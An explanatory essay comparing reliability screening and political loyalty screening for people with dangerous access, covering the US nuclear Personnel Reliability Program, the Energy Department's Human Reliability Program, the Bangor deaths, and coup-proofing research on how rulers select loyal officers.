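# Screening for reliability and screening for political loyalty

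## Two different questions about a person with dangerous access

Governments screen people before giving them the means to launch a nuclear weapon or shut down a system on which many lives depend. That screening can have two different aims. An officer on a missile crew, for example, has the access and knowledge to take part in a launch. Her superiors may want to know whether she could fail at the job, or whether someone could force her to misuse her access. They may also want to know whose side she would take if they came into conflict with one another, or if she received an order she thought was wrong.

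Reliability screening means selecting and monitoring people for sobriety, mental stability, competence, honesty and resistance to coercion, while loyalty screening does so for allegiance to a particular ruler, party or faction. The two share many tools, such as interviews, background checks and reports from colleagues, so outsiders can easily confuse them.

Coercibility, or how easily someone could force or blackmail a person into misusing their access, comes under reliability, although it often has little to do with character. An honest and sober officer with a brother in a foreign prison is coercible through no fault of her own. The US Department of Defense certifies and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The program's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), requires officials to consider whether a person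 is hiding something that would damage their standing if it came out. By that standard, vulnerability depends partly on what society punishes, so the secrets that expose people to blackmail can change from one decade to another.

It also matters what a person is loyal to. Allegiance to the state is a commitment to the country and its lawful order, not to whoever holds office. American officers swear this allegiance, and the U.S. Army's *Oath of Commissioned Officers* commits them to "support and defend the Constitution" without naming a president or party. Congress set the wording in the U.S. Code's *Oath of office* (2024), and civil servants take the same oath.

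The oath German soldiers swore changed twice in under two years. Under the Weimar Republic, they swore loyalty to the constitution and promised to obey the president and their superiors. After Hitler became chancellor in 1933, they swore loyalty to their people and country instead, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Soldiers swear an oath of loyalty to Hitler*. On 2 August 1934, the day President Hindenburg died, all military personnel took a new oath, promising "unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler" in the text the museum reproduces. A soldier who took all three oaths could have been equally sober and competent throughout, even though the side he promised to take had changed.

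### The threats behind each screen

Reliability screening addresses the risks of accident, theft, blackmail and unauthorized use. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping the arsenal safe and under control, describes an "always/never rule": a nuclear weapon must always work when the president authorizes its use and must never detonate otherwise. A drunk technician can break the "never" half by causing an accident, an indebted guard by selling what he is guarding, and a blackmailed guard by opening a gate. An officer who is incapacitated on duty may break the "always" half by being unable to carry out a valid order.

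Feroz Hassan Khan, who once worked in Pakistan's nuclear establishment, lists insider motives in his 2009 *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*. They include political gain, spying and religious fanaticism as well as money, revenge, grudges, jealousy and psychiatric disorder. A well-trained spy may be sober, solvent, calm and very good at the work, so a reliability screen that looked only at drink, debt and mental health could miss him.

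This is presumably why the Department of Defense requires "allegiance to the United States" in the same sentence of its manual as emotional stability, personal integrity and sound judgment. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a trade-press guide, lists the same criteria as still current. The best-known reliability program in the world therefore does consider allegiance, but to the country, and an officer who despises the sitting president can meet that requirement.

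Loyalty screening responds to the threat of coups, defection and refusal of orders. Rulers have some reason to fear coups. *Coup-proofing*, a statistical study of rulers' defences, cites research that attributes almost half of all irregular changes of leader to coups, and 60 percent of extra-constitutional changes in autocracies. Coup-proofing means measures a ruler takes to make the armed forces less willing or less able to overthrow or resist him. The political scientist Lindsay Cohn (2025) described one of them, filling command posts with loyalists, in *Trump's Military Purge Spells Trouble for Democracy and Defense*, which discusses the dismissal of senior American officers. She argued that such measures also make troops more likely to obey when a regime orders them to suppress protest at home. In her account, officers in a democracy serve the state and not any particular leader.

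The difference between the two screens is clearest when an officer does not carry out an order. Suppose an officer receives a valid launch order and is too drunk to carry it out. Anyone would call that a failure of reliability. If a sober officer refuses an order to fire on a peaceful crowd because the law forbids it, a ruler who wants the crowd gone will also count her as a failure, and will wish he had identified her in advance. A state that asks for allegiance to its laws will not fault her, because she did what her oath required.

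### How the traits come apart

The table sets reliability against loyalty to the ruler, with an invented officer in each cell.

| | Loyal to the ruler | Not loyal to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A sober, skilled officer with no debts who admires the president and would follow him in a dispute with the courts | An equally sober and skilled officer who votes for the opposition, carries out lawful orders from any government and refuses unlawful ones |
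| **Unreliable** | A party member of twenty years who would die for the leader, drinks before his shifts and owes a casino more than he earns | An officer with the same debts who sells the guard schedule to a group that is planning a coup |

The admirer of the president and the person who sells the guard schedule are easy to judge, at least while the president and the courts agree. People argue about the party member who drinks and the opposition voter. A reliability screen rejects the drinker and accepts the opposition voter, while a loyalty screen does the reverse. If the ruler has only one post to fill, he has to decide which of them he fears more.

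If the table's columns measured allegiance to the state rather than to the president, the opposition voter would move to the loyal side without changing any beliefs. The president's admirer might move the other way if the courts ruled against the president. A program that asks candidates about "loyalty" without saying to whom therefore leaves its criterion for admission undefined.

American officials came across the same separation in their own files during the Cold War. In 1957 the Commission on Government Security, a body that Congress had set up to review the federal security programs, concluded that every loyalty case is a security case but that the converse does not hold. Its examples, as Walz (1957), in *Security Report Urges Revamping of U.S. Program*, reported for the *New York Times*, were a man who talks too freely when drunk and a man whose sexual conduct exposes him to blackmail.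 Both were security risks in the Commission's eyes, and both might be loyal Americans. It wanted agencies to be able to move such "loyal security risks" to posts that were not sensitive, and to spare them the stigma of disloyalty. ("Loyal" here meant loyal to the United States, so the Commission was separating reliability from allegiance to the state and had no president's following in mind.)

Loyal people were often dismissed as security risks. The lawyer Samuel Liberman reviewed the Commission's findings in *Protection of the National Security and Preservation of Basic American Rights* (1958). He reported that the overwhelming majority of civilian "security-risk" dismissals under the executive order of the time rested on unsuitability for the job. Under that order, agencies weighed drinking, drug addiction, illness and criminal conduct by the same national-security standard as political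 allegiance. The Commission proposed to reserve the security label for cases of reasonable doubt about loyalty and to treat the rest as ordinary questions of fitness. Its finding is good evidence that one program can mix the two questions for years, and that outsiders cannot tell from the number of dismissals alone which question led to them.

### Limits on what one person can do

Screeners make mistakes, and people change after they pass screening. Nuclear forces therefore also use devices and procedures that limit what any one person can do, however well that person was screened.

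The best known is the two-person rule. The Department of Defense requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a US nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized. In missile silos, the equipment enforces the rule because a launch takes two keys. *Two-man rule*, on the website The President and the Bomb, explains that the keys sit too far apart for one person to turn both in time. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* applies the idea to nuclear explosives and to any "other crucial asset" that the department specifies.

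The rule still depends on screening. A U.S. Air Force instruction requires both members of the pair to hold PRP certification. The Department of Defense also forbids units from pairing two people who have only interim certification, which an officer can hold while a background investigation is open.

Suppose that a launch requires two officers, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting an unauthorized launch, and that their failings are independent. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that both attempt it is one in a million. If each instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing a genuine order, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.999², or about two in a thousand. Compared with relying on one officer, requiring both makes an unauthorized launch a thousand times less likely but roughly doubles the chance of a refusal.

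That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two people fail independently. This is a fair assumption for drink, debt or a breakdown, which tend to affect one person at a time, but a poor one for politics. Two officers who belong to the same faction may well turn their keys together, and in that case the two-person rule adds almost no protection.

A permissive action link is a lock in or on a weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Missile crews similarly need a launch code that they do not hold. According to the Department of Defense, they receive it in a message sent after the president authorizes the launch. Two officers who agreed to launch on their own would therefore lack the code. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats coded locks, personnel monitoring and the two-person rule as complementary measures against accidental or unauthorized use.

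A lock moves some of the trust to the people who make, store and distribute the codes. The Department of Defense classes them as holders of "critical" positions, the same category as missile crews. A lock can stop an officer who wants to fire without an order, but it cannot make an unwilling officer turn a key. A ruler who mainly worries about refusal therefore gets no help from the code, and by the arithmetic above, requiring a second officer leaves him slightly worse off. He has to select people who will obey him.

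### Why nuclear forces, and what remains to be answered

Nuclear forces are the best-documented case of this kind of screening, largely because the United States publishes its rules. The Department of Defense's PRP manual, which is cleared for public release, sets out the criteria, lists the jobs they cover, and requires each part of the department to report every year how many people it certified, how many it removed, and why. Officials say in the manual that special care is needed because of the weapons' destructive power and the political consequences of an accident or an unauthorized act.

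Much less is public about screening elsewhere. Khan outlined Pakistan's system, including a two-man and sometimes a three-man rule, but wrote that details of its security procedures could not be made public. Even the American manual cites inspection instructions that remain classified. Published criteria also show only what officials say they look for, so they would not reveal an unwritten preference for the ruler's friends.

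Several questions follow. How does each screen work in practice, and how much competence does a ruler lose by selecting for loyalty? How can officials turn a reliability screen into a loyalty screen without changing its name or paperwork? Which screen did the United States, the Soviet Union and Pakistan apply to the people who handled their nuclear weapons? And if a regime had automated most of the state's work and had only a few human operators left, would it demand reliability or loyalty from them?

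## How the US nuclear program screens for reliability

In the US Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), a single commander, called the certifying official, decides whether someone may work with nuclear weapons. This commander is responsible for the unit's nuclear operations and must see subordinates in person often enough to keep judging them. Investigators, clinicians and security staff provide information and advice, but the Department of Defense calls PRP "the commander's program" and holds the commander alone accountable for deciding who is fit for duty.

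The Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, last amended the program's manual in May 2022 to update references and office names. The department's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed that version as current in July 2026. The Air Force has added more detailed rules in its *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024).

### From candidate to certified officer

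Suppose the Air Force wants to put a lieutenant on a missile crew. She smoked cannabis a few times at university, saw a counsellor for several months after her father died, and fell behind on a credit card while paying for his funeral.

How closely officials screen a candidate depends partly on the post. The Defense Department classes a post as "critical" if the holder has access to a weapon and knows enough to tamper with it unnoticed, could directly or indirectly cause a launch, or handles launch codes and similar material. Missile crews and the pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft hold critical posts. A "controlled" post gives access to a weapon without that knowledge, or involves guarding weapons or access to them. Crane operators and armed guards usually hold controlled posts. Cooks and clerks need no certification, and commanders must review the list of posts every year to keep it as short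 as the mission allows.

The Air Force checks active-duty candidates against the program's standards before they leave for training or a nuclear assignment. The commander at the new base then formally certifies them. Critical posts require Top Secret eligibility based on an investigation no more than five years old, while controlled posts require only Secret. The program's parent instruction, reproduced in the President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, also requires U.S. citizenship. Candidates fill in a long security questionnaire and update it every five years. Between updates, security officials can pick up new adverse information through "continuous vetting". Some nuclear command and control posts also require random polygraph examinations, limited to counterintelligence questions.

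Next, a clinician whom the department calls the "competent medical authority" reviews the candidate's health records, including mental-health and dental records. The clinician, who may be a physician, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, must evaluate her in person only if the records are inadequate, and adds a mental-health consultation "when indicated". The clinician alone decides which medical facts bear on her suitability, and the commander then decides whether those facts disqualify her.

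The commander reads her personnel file and interviews her himself. The department forbids him to combine this interview with the orientation for all newcomers. He explains the standards and tells her that she must report problems in her own life and in her colleagues' behavior. The Air Force also requires a drug test within 30 duty days before or after her first certification, and another every calendar year for certified military personnel.

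To certify her, the commander must find that she is dependable, mentally alert, technically proficient enough for the job and able to adapt to changing conditions, including emergencies. He must also be satisfied with her social adjustment, emotional stability, integrity, judgment and allegiance to the United States. Finally, she needs "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", which bears on whether she would carry out a launch order. An officer who had come to believe that using the weapons was wrong could fail this criterion even if sober, honest and free of debt.

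### What counts against a candidate

The department gives commanders nine suitability factors, each with examples of what should worry them and what might reassure them.

| Factor | What may raise concern | What may offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct | Lying to officials; hiding conduct that invites blackmail | Correcting a false statement before anyone challenges it |
| Emotional, mental and personality disorders | A condition that may impair judgment; refusal of prescribed treatment; poor motivation | A recent clinical opinion that the condition is under control; a temporary cause that has passed |
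| Finances | Unpaid debts; gambling problems; unexplained wealth | Job loss or a medical emergency as the cause; honest efforts to repay |
| Criminal conduct | One serious crime or several lesser ones; credible allegations, even without charges | Acquittal; clear rehabilitation |
| Drugs | Any misuse; failure to complete treatment | A single or distant episode; successful treatment |
| Alcohol | Drunk driving; arriving drunk for duty; binge drinking | Treatment followed by at least 12 months without alcohol |
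| Sexual harassment and assault | Unwelcome advances; pressure on a subordinate; assault | Conduct that was not recent and did not recur |
| Security violations | Deliberate, repeated or negligent breaches | An isolated mistake; poor training |
| Misuse of computer systems | Unauthorized entry, changes or removal of software | An accident that the person promptly tried to correct |

Commanders may not count sexual orientation against anyone. Otherwise, the department asks them to consider the whole person and reach an "overall common sense judgment". The lieutenant would probably pass because her counselling followed a bereavement, her debt had a cause largely outside her control, and cannabis use before military service does not by itself disqualify anyone.

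An officer can also make herself harder to coerce. If she has been hiding an affair and tells her commander about it, he may count that in her favor under the guidance on personal conduct. A blackmailer then loses much of his power over her, though she may still fear that he will tell her husband.

For some problems the commander has no discretion. He must reject or remove anyone who meets one of these conditions:

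- failing or refusing prescribed treatment after a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder
- trafficking, growing, processing, making or selling illegal drugs, including cannabis products
- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder
- revocation of the person's security clearance
- the commander's own loss of confidence in the person's reliability

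The Air Force adds a positive drug test that an investigation has substantiated. Under the especially strict rule on drugs that can cause flashbacks, the commander would have to turn the lieutenant down if she had taken LSD even once at one of those university parties, however well she had done since.

Debt and mental illness are not on the mandatory list, so a commander must judge them case by case. Loss of confidence, unlike the other grounds, depends on the commander's opinion of the officer. It lets him act on a worrying pattern that no other rule covers, but he could also misuse it, including for political ends.

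### From observation to removal

After certification, the commander must observe the lieutenant frequently, and he considers her behavior on and off duty. Before medical staff treat her, she has to tell them that she is in the program. If they prescribe a psychoactive, narcotic or sedating drug that could impair her decisions, they must notify the commander immediately. When she returns from more than 60 days of leave or deployment during which nobody could evaluate her, he interviews her again and staff check her records for that period.

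She must also report colleagues whose behavior may affect their reliability. The Department of the Air Force warns that failing to report may cast doubt on her own reliability.

Suppose that two years later the police stop her for drunk driving. The commander must at least suspend her from nuclear duties while he looks into the incident and consults the clinician. The suspension can last three months at first, and he can extend it three months at a time, up to a total of one year. If she completes treatment and the clinician gives a favorable prognosis, he may return her to duty. In the Air Force, if the problem still affects her reliability, he must finish decertifying her by the end of that year.

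A second official must approve a decertification. Within 15 working days of deciding that the lieutenant no longer meets the standards, the commander must give her his reasons in writing. A reviewing official at a higher level of command then examines the case and may ask her, the clinician or others for more information. If he approves, the removal goes on her permanent record; otherwise, the Air Force destroys the case file. This review gives the lieutenant some protection against a commander who panics or holds a grudge, but less against pressure from the top, because both officials belong to the same chain of command.

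She may return later only if the reason for her removal no longer exists and the head of the service or agency approves. If she lost her certification because of alcohol use disorder, she must first complete intensive treatment, follow an aftercare program strictly for a year and receive a favorable psychological evaluation. The Air Force also lets her request reconsideration herself and submit evidence. If she succeeds, she goes through the initial screening again.

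### The Energy Department's program

The Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the warheads, runs a separate Human Reliability Program under Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The program covers people with access to nuclear explosive devices and to certain materials and facilities. It sets standards for both physical and mental suitability, according to Lexaris' *Human Reliability Program*, which reproduces the regulation.

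The two departments differ most in their psychological assessments. The text reproduced on FindLaw requires every new Energy Department candidate to take an approved psychological test and a semi-structured interview, which uses prepared questions but allows follow-ups. People already in the program have another interview when they seek recertification, and evaluators can add a test if they see a reason to. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, a designated physician then considers the results together with the medical evaluation and the person's use of legal drugs.

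Employers must also give the physician and the psychologist an analysis of what the job involves, and neither may assess the candidate without it. The analysis helps them judge how a condition would affect the work. A mild hand tremor, for instance, might matter a great deal in someone who assembles explosive components but very little in someone who checks documents.

The program's regulation, Part 712, may now have an expiry date. In May 2026, the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating*, a rule that added conditional end dates to a list of regulations including Part 712. Each would lapse unless the department extended it in time. The department promised to withdraw the rule if it received significant adverse comments. The eCFR's online text of Part 712, *Human Reliability Program*, showed a change in late June or early July, which may have been this one.

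### How many people the Defense Department removed

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the Defense Department's annual reports on the program from 1975 to 1990. In 1975 the program covered 119,625 people, and commanders decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. In 1990 they decertified 1,900 out of 66,510, or 2.9 percent.

Abrams attributed the smaller program to cuts in the number of weapons and storage sites, and to automated security systems that reduced the need for guards. He thought the removal rate fell mainly because of the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. The timing fits only loosely, since the rate stayed close to 5 percent through 1983, then fell to 3.6 percent in 1984 and 2.6 percent in 1986. Surveys do support him on drug use. The share of military respondents who said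 they had used drugs in the past 30 days fell from 27 percent in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985.

Drug abuse was still the largest cause of removal over the whole period, with 19,863 cases, or 30 percent. Another 20 percent fell under character traits, a category that covered aberrant behavior and mental or physical traits that could make someone unreliable. Courts-martial, serious civil convictions and contempt for authority accounted for 16 percent, poor attitude or motivation for 15 percent, alcohol abuse for 11 percent and negligence for 8 percent. (The attitude figures cover only 1978 to 1989.)

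These shares partly reflect what the armed forces chose to test for and punish. In 1985, heavy drinking was almost twice as common among military personnel as among civilians, while drug use was less common. Yet commanders removed nearly three times as many people for drugs as for alcohol between 1975 and 1990. The armed forces banned drugs outright but did not ban off-duty drinking, and a urine test can reveal drug use from days earlier.

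None of the six categories was political disloyalty, and the department's current reporting form has no heading for it. An officer whose allegiance came into doubt might lose her security clearance first, which would end her certification automatically. A commander could also have removed someone for an unwelcome opinion and recorded it as a poor attitude, but the totals can't show whether that ever happened.

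The 1990 figures do not support Abrams's further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. The figures count people whom commanders caught and removed during the year, including some removed for negligence or poor motivation. The number of unstable people whom nobody noticed could have been higher or lower. Similarly, a falling removal rate can mean that fewer people had problems or that commanders found fewer of them.

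The services still report such figures to the department every year, but the manual does not require anyone to publish them.

### The deaths at Bangor

Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men with ties to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed other people or themselves. Of about 5,000 servicemen at the base, 1,024 were in the program, and they were responsible for some 1,700 nuclear weapons, most of them on Trident submarines. According to Abrams, all four men had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing that might have disqualified them.

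Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, killed himself while on guard at the weapons facility in January 1989. For several weeks he had talked about suicide, injured himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Abrams wrote that a report of this behavior would have led to Jelly's removal.

That July, Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska*, murdered an elderly couple in their home. He was one of the crew members responsible for carrying out an order to launch the submarine's 24 missiles. The Navy reviewed his records and said it found no problem with his screening. In August, police arrested Commander William Pawlyk after he killed a man and a woman. Pawlyk led a reserve unit in Oregon and had previously served on a nuclear submarine and held a command at Bangor.

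In January 1990, Shyam Drizpaul, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*, killed two fellow crew members and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. Navy investigators later learned that people knew he drank heavily and carried an unregistered handgun, and that he had claimed to be a trained assassin. Nobody had told his superiors. Admiral Charles Larson, who led the US Pacific Command, called this a "significant lapse in security".

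Jelly and Drizpaul had both shown clear warning signs, so better reporting might well have led commanders to remove them. It is less clear that better reporting would have helped with Metcalf and Pawlyk, since Abrams describes no earlier warnings in either case. None of the deaths involved a nuclear weapon, and neither technician could have launched a missile alone. Four cases around a single base are weak evidence of how common such failures were elsewhere, because the base drew attention only after the deaths.

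### Objections and reforms

The Navy and other parts of the armed forces reviewed their programs after the deaths. Abrams doubted that these reviews would lead to fundamental changes. He favored five improvements that the Defense Department had not adopted. The table compares them with the current rules of both departments.

| Abrams's recommendation | Defense Department | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
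| Have a physician examine every candidate | A clinician reviews records and examines the candidate only if they are inadequate | A designated physician assesses every candidate |
| Tell the physician what the work involves | Clinicians receive training in the program's purpose | Employers must supply a job analysis |
| Hold an interview that assesses emotional stability | The commander interviews; a mental-health consultation follows only "when indicated" | Every candidate has a psychological interview |
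| Use standardized psychological tests | Not required for ordinary entry | Required at entry |
| Monitor people more systematically | Continuous evaluation and reporting by colleagues, with yearly drug tests for Air Force personnel | Yearly medical assessments |

The Defense Department has therefore made the most progress on monitoring and hardly any on testing. One argument for that choice is that some illnesses begin only after people enter the service, so a test on entry could not catch them. In one study that Abrams cited, the Navy discharged 8.7 percent of 11,000 recruits for psychiatric illness during their first enlistment.

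Tests also work poorly when the thing they look for is very rare. Suppose 10 of the 66,510 people in the program in 1990 were going to kill someone, and a test would catch 9 of them but wrongly flag 5 percent of everyone else. (The 10 and the test's accuracy are invented.) The test would flag 3,325 harmless people, more than the department removed that year for all causes combined. This is a good argument against rejecting people on a test score alone, but a weaker one against the Energy Department's approach, in which a psychologist can use the interview to look into a worrying result.

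Monitoring depends on people telling the truth about themselves and their friends, but the program gives them reasons not to. An officer who seeks help for depression may lose her nuclear duties, and her supervisor will learn why. Anyone who shows any sign of suicidal behavior is suspended until a mental-health professional has assessed them. That rule would have taken Jelly off guard duty if someone had spoken up, but it could also lead someone in his position to hide what he was going through.

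The Department of the Air Force addresses the stigma by stating that losing certification is "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action" and need not count against a person in other jobs. It also tells commanders not to use the program simply to avoid risk. These assurances may help, but a permanent record of the removal makes them harder to believe.

The Department of Defense gives sexual assault victims more privacy than people who seek treatment after other kinds of trauma. A victim can report the assault confidentially, and if it affects her work, the clinician can ask the commander to suspend her without revealing what happened. After another kind of trauma, the clinician keeps the event private but must tell the commander about any diagnosis and treatment that may affect reliability. The department presumably considers this necessary because the commander has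 to decide whether the person is safe to work and can't do so without knowing something about the condition.

Abrams also noted that the department had begun to call PRP a peacetime program and to accept that its procedures might be impractical in war. Unscreened people could then end up controlling nuclear weapons during a crisis. The current manual allows the services to set up faster screening for people they need in wartime, but it doesn't specify how many of the usual checks they may shorten.

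## How rulers screen for loyalty, and what it costs them

A urine test can show whether an officer uses drugs, but no test can show whether he would join a coup next year, and he may not know himself. Rulers therefore judge loyalty by what they can see, such as an officer's relatives, party membership, friends and house. Officers know roughly what the ruler looks at, though, so a disloyal one who wants a command will try to appear loyal.

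### How rulers look for loyalty, and how officers fake it

Stacking, or filling command posts with loyalists, relies mostly on an officer's record. The ruler can see which orders an officer has carried out, which patrons he has served and what he says in public. Saddam Hussein gave particularly sensitive posts in Iraq to members of his Ba'ath Party, fellow Sunni Arabs and men from the area around his home town, according to *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015). Rulers also stack the interior and defense ministries, so that a relative or loyalist controls forces that would have to put down a coup. Such forces were crucial in defeating a coup attempt in Gabon in 2019, according to *Coup-proofing*.

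A good record is easy to fake. An officer can praise the ruler at every parade and obey every routine order without ever facing the test that matters, which is whether he would stay loyal if the ruler looked likely to fall.

In a purge, the ruler removes officers he already distrusts. He may have seen them meet someone he suspects, or noticed that their troops admire them. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argued that rulers who fear coups often distrust officers who have proven themselves in battle, because such men can also organize a conspiracy and persuade others to join it.

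A purge may frighten the remaining officers, since it suggests that the ruler can find plotters. But an ambitious officer may exploit it by denouncing a loyal rival to seem loyal himself, and an able one can hide his ability and wait. Purges are also risky for the ruler, because officers who expect to be purged next have little to lose by acting against him first. This may be why some of the research reviewed in *Coup-proofing* finds that rulers take protective measures when the danger of a coup is low.

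Kinship and ethnicity are much harder to fake than a record, but they are weaker evidence of loyalty than a ruler might hope. The political scientist Philip Roessler, whom McMahon and Slantchev cite, argued that rulers use ethnicity as a shortcut because they cannot observe loyalty directly. McMahon and Slantchev think ethnic screening works instead because members of a privileged group already do well under the existing order and so have less to gain from overthrowing it. In Burundi, after a coup in 1965 and the end of the monarchy in 1966, only three of the 17 officers on the National Revolutionary Council came from the Hutu majority. South Africa under apartheid kept non-white soldiers out of combat roles and assigned them to cooking or equipment repair.

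Someone who shares a ruler's background may still want power for himself. Milton Obote of Uganda, a northerner, had reason to trust other northerners more than southerners, who had grievances against his government. He came to fear his general Idi Amin, whose family also came from the north, and demoted him, but Amin overthrew him in 1971.

Party membership is easier to acquire, since anyone who wants a career can join. The Iraqi regime had a slogan, "the good military man is the good Baathist", and Saddam seems to have taken membership as a sign of ability as well as loyalty. He learned that it was not a reliable sign of ability when many of his Ba'athist commanders fought badly after he invaded Iran in 1980.

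Informers tell the ruler what officers say in private and whom they meet. He may also set up several security agencies with overlapping jobs, each reporting directly to him, so that no single agency can conceal a plot. The American PRP also relies on reports from colleagues, but officers in it are supposed to report problems such as a friend's drinking, while a ruler's informers listen for signs of disloyalty, such as jokes about him. Officers who assume that someone is listening will keep such remarks to themselves, and informers who need something to report may invent them.

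This kind of surveillance can also damage an army. Talmadge expects rulers who fear coups to restrict communication between units, because officers who meet to exchange battlefield reports could also plan a coup. She also expects officers in such armies to stop reporting bad news to their superiors, so a ruler who closely monitors his officers' conversations could still know very little about the war.

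Rewards give an officer a reason to defend the ruler, whatever he thinks of him. A colonel who owes his salary, his house and his brother's job to the ruler could lose them all if the ruler falls. The ruler needs to know only what the colonel would lose, which is easier to check than what he believes. But the colonel can move money abroad or get coup plotters to promise that he will keep everything, and the ruler may not find out.

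The kind of reward also matters. A higher salary gives an officer more to lose without making his unit more capable of staging a coup, whereas new weapons might make it much more capable. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Syria, where the Assad regime sent its advanced T-72 tanks first to the units it considered closest. Their commanders came from the Assads' Alawite minority and sometimes from the family.

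A ruler can also protect himself without judging anyone's loyalty, for instance by building a rival armed force to fight any unit that rebels. Talmadge cites research by Erica De Bruin, who found that such forces do not reduce the number of coup attempts but do make successful coups less common.

### Why an able subordinate may be more dangerous

The loyalty–competence trade-off is the claim that a ruler who selects for loyalty gets less able subordinates. Part of the reason is that he has fewer candidates to choose from. If he considers only 10 of his 100 colonels, and ability has nothing to do with which 10, there is a 90 percent chance that he has excluded the best one.

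The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proposed a less obvious reason in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. In it, a ruler depends on a vizier, or chief adviser, to deal with an enemy. An able vizier is better at judging how strong the enemy is, so he has a better idea of when betrayal would benefit him. The ruler therefore prefers someone less able, who also costs less to keep loyal. But he avoids hiring a complete fool, who would waste resources on enemies who pose little danger.

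McMahon and Slantchev object that in this model a vizier's ability doesn't affect his chances of defeating the enemy. If a less able vizier is also more likely to lose the fight, as seems plausible, the ruler saves much less by hiring him.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) presents a later model that does not depend on the vizier's judgment of the enemy. In it, a subordinate repeatedly decides how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. He also has another job, such as running economic policy. His "outside option" is what he could expect if he stopped serving the dictator. A talented finance minister might find work under the next government, but a mediocre one probably would not, so the mediocre minister has more reason to keep the dictator in power.

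### Whether rulers have to choose

The "guardianship dilemma" is the old worry that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev argue that this reasoning is incomplete because a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies, so a serious enemy makes a coup less attractive.

In their model, the ruler picks a general and gives him resources, and the general decides whether to stage a coup. The strength of his army is his ability multiplied by his resources, and its chance of winning a fight is

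army's strength ÷ (army's strength + opponent's strength).

The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. A loyal general receives a benefit *b* if he defeats the outside enemy. A general who stages a coup pays a cost *c*, and he gets the full benefit of ruling, which is set at 1, only if he beats both the guards and the enemy. He stays loyal when

*b* × (chance of beating the enemy) ≥ (chance of beating the guards) × (chance of beating the enemy) − *c*.

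Suppose the army has a strength of 4, a number invented for this example, and that *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs. The general has an 80 percent chance of beating the guards. If the enemy has a strength of 1, he also has an 80 percent chance of beating the enemy. Loyalty is then worth 0.20 to him and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. If the enemy has a strength of 4, his chance of beating it is only 50 percent. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal.

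In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general's ability and resources affect his decision whether to stage a coup only through their product. A ruler who thinks an army is too strong can therefore appoint a worse general or give a good one fewer resources. He should always give a good one fewer resources, they argue, because he has to pay for resources but not for talent. He hires the ablest general he can find in the groups that benefit most from the existing order, and limits the general's resources if he must. On this view, a ruler doesn't have to choose between loyalty and competence. Coups happen in the model only when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. For instance, a ruler who overestimates the enemy may give the general enough troops to overthrow him.

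This argument assumes that the ruler can recognize ability, that the privileged groups contain enough of it, and that he can adjust each subordinate's power by degrees. He can vary how many tanks a general commands, but he can only give a missile officer a launch key or withhold it.

McMahon and Slantchev tested their view on Iraq, which looked like a clear case of a ruler choosing loyalty over ability. After the failures of 1980, Saddam replaced many of his commanders with men who had won battles, while still drawing on the privileged groups, and the army fought better. If he had valued ability only because of the war, he should have removed these capable and now dangerous men once it ended in 1988. McMahon and Slantchev therefore looked up what had happened by 1990 or 1991 to the 27 men who had served with Saddam in the high command during the war's last two years.

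| Outcome after the war | Number of commanders |
|---|---|
| Kept the same post | 11 |
| Won promotion | 8 |
| Retired | 2 |
| Died in combat | 1 |
| Died in an accident | 1 |
| Unknown | 4 |

Even if Saddam purged all four of the men whose fate is unknown, he kept 19 of the 25 who had not died, or 76 percent. This is fair evidence that a very suspicious ruler was willing to keep proven commanders near the top, but weaker evidence that he faced no trade-off. The men in the high command had already satisfied him politically, so their careers are not evidence about abler officers who never got that far. The peace was also short, since Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and then needed good commanders again.

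Paine (2022) pointed out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a general can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by keeping his troops in their barracks when a popular uprising or a rebellion threatens the regime. Paine argued that dictators fear competent armies more for this reason than because of the danger of a coup. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to risk their lives for the old ruler. He can expect them to fight for him only if the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite, including them.

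If crowds demand free elections, a well-trained general may expect to keep his job whoever wins, but the ruler's incompetent cousin, who commands another division, can expect to lose his. If the crowds instead follow revolutionaries who shoot officers, both men have good reason to fight for the ruler.

Paine's argument exposes a gap in McMahon and Slantchev's solution. A strong enemy may deter a general from seizing power, but it won't make him defend the ruler if he could do equally well under the enemy. A ruler may therefore want the cousin in command even when he sees little danger of a coup.

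### Which threats shape an army

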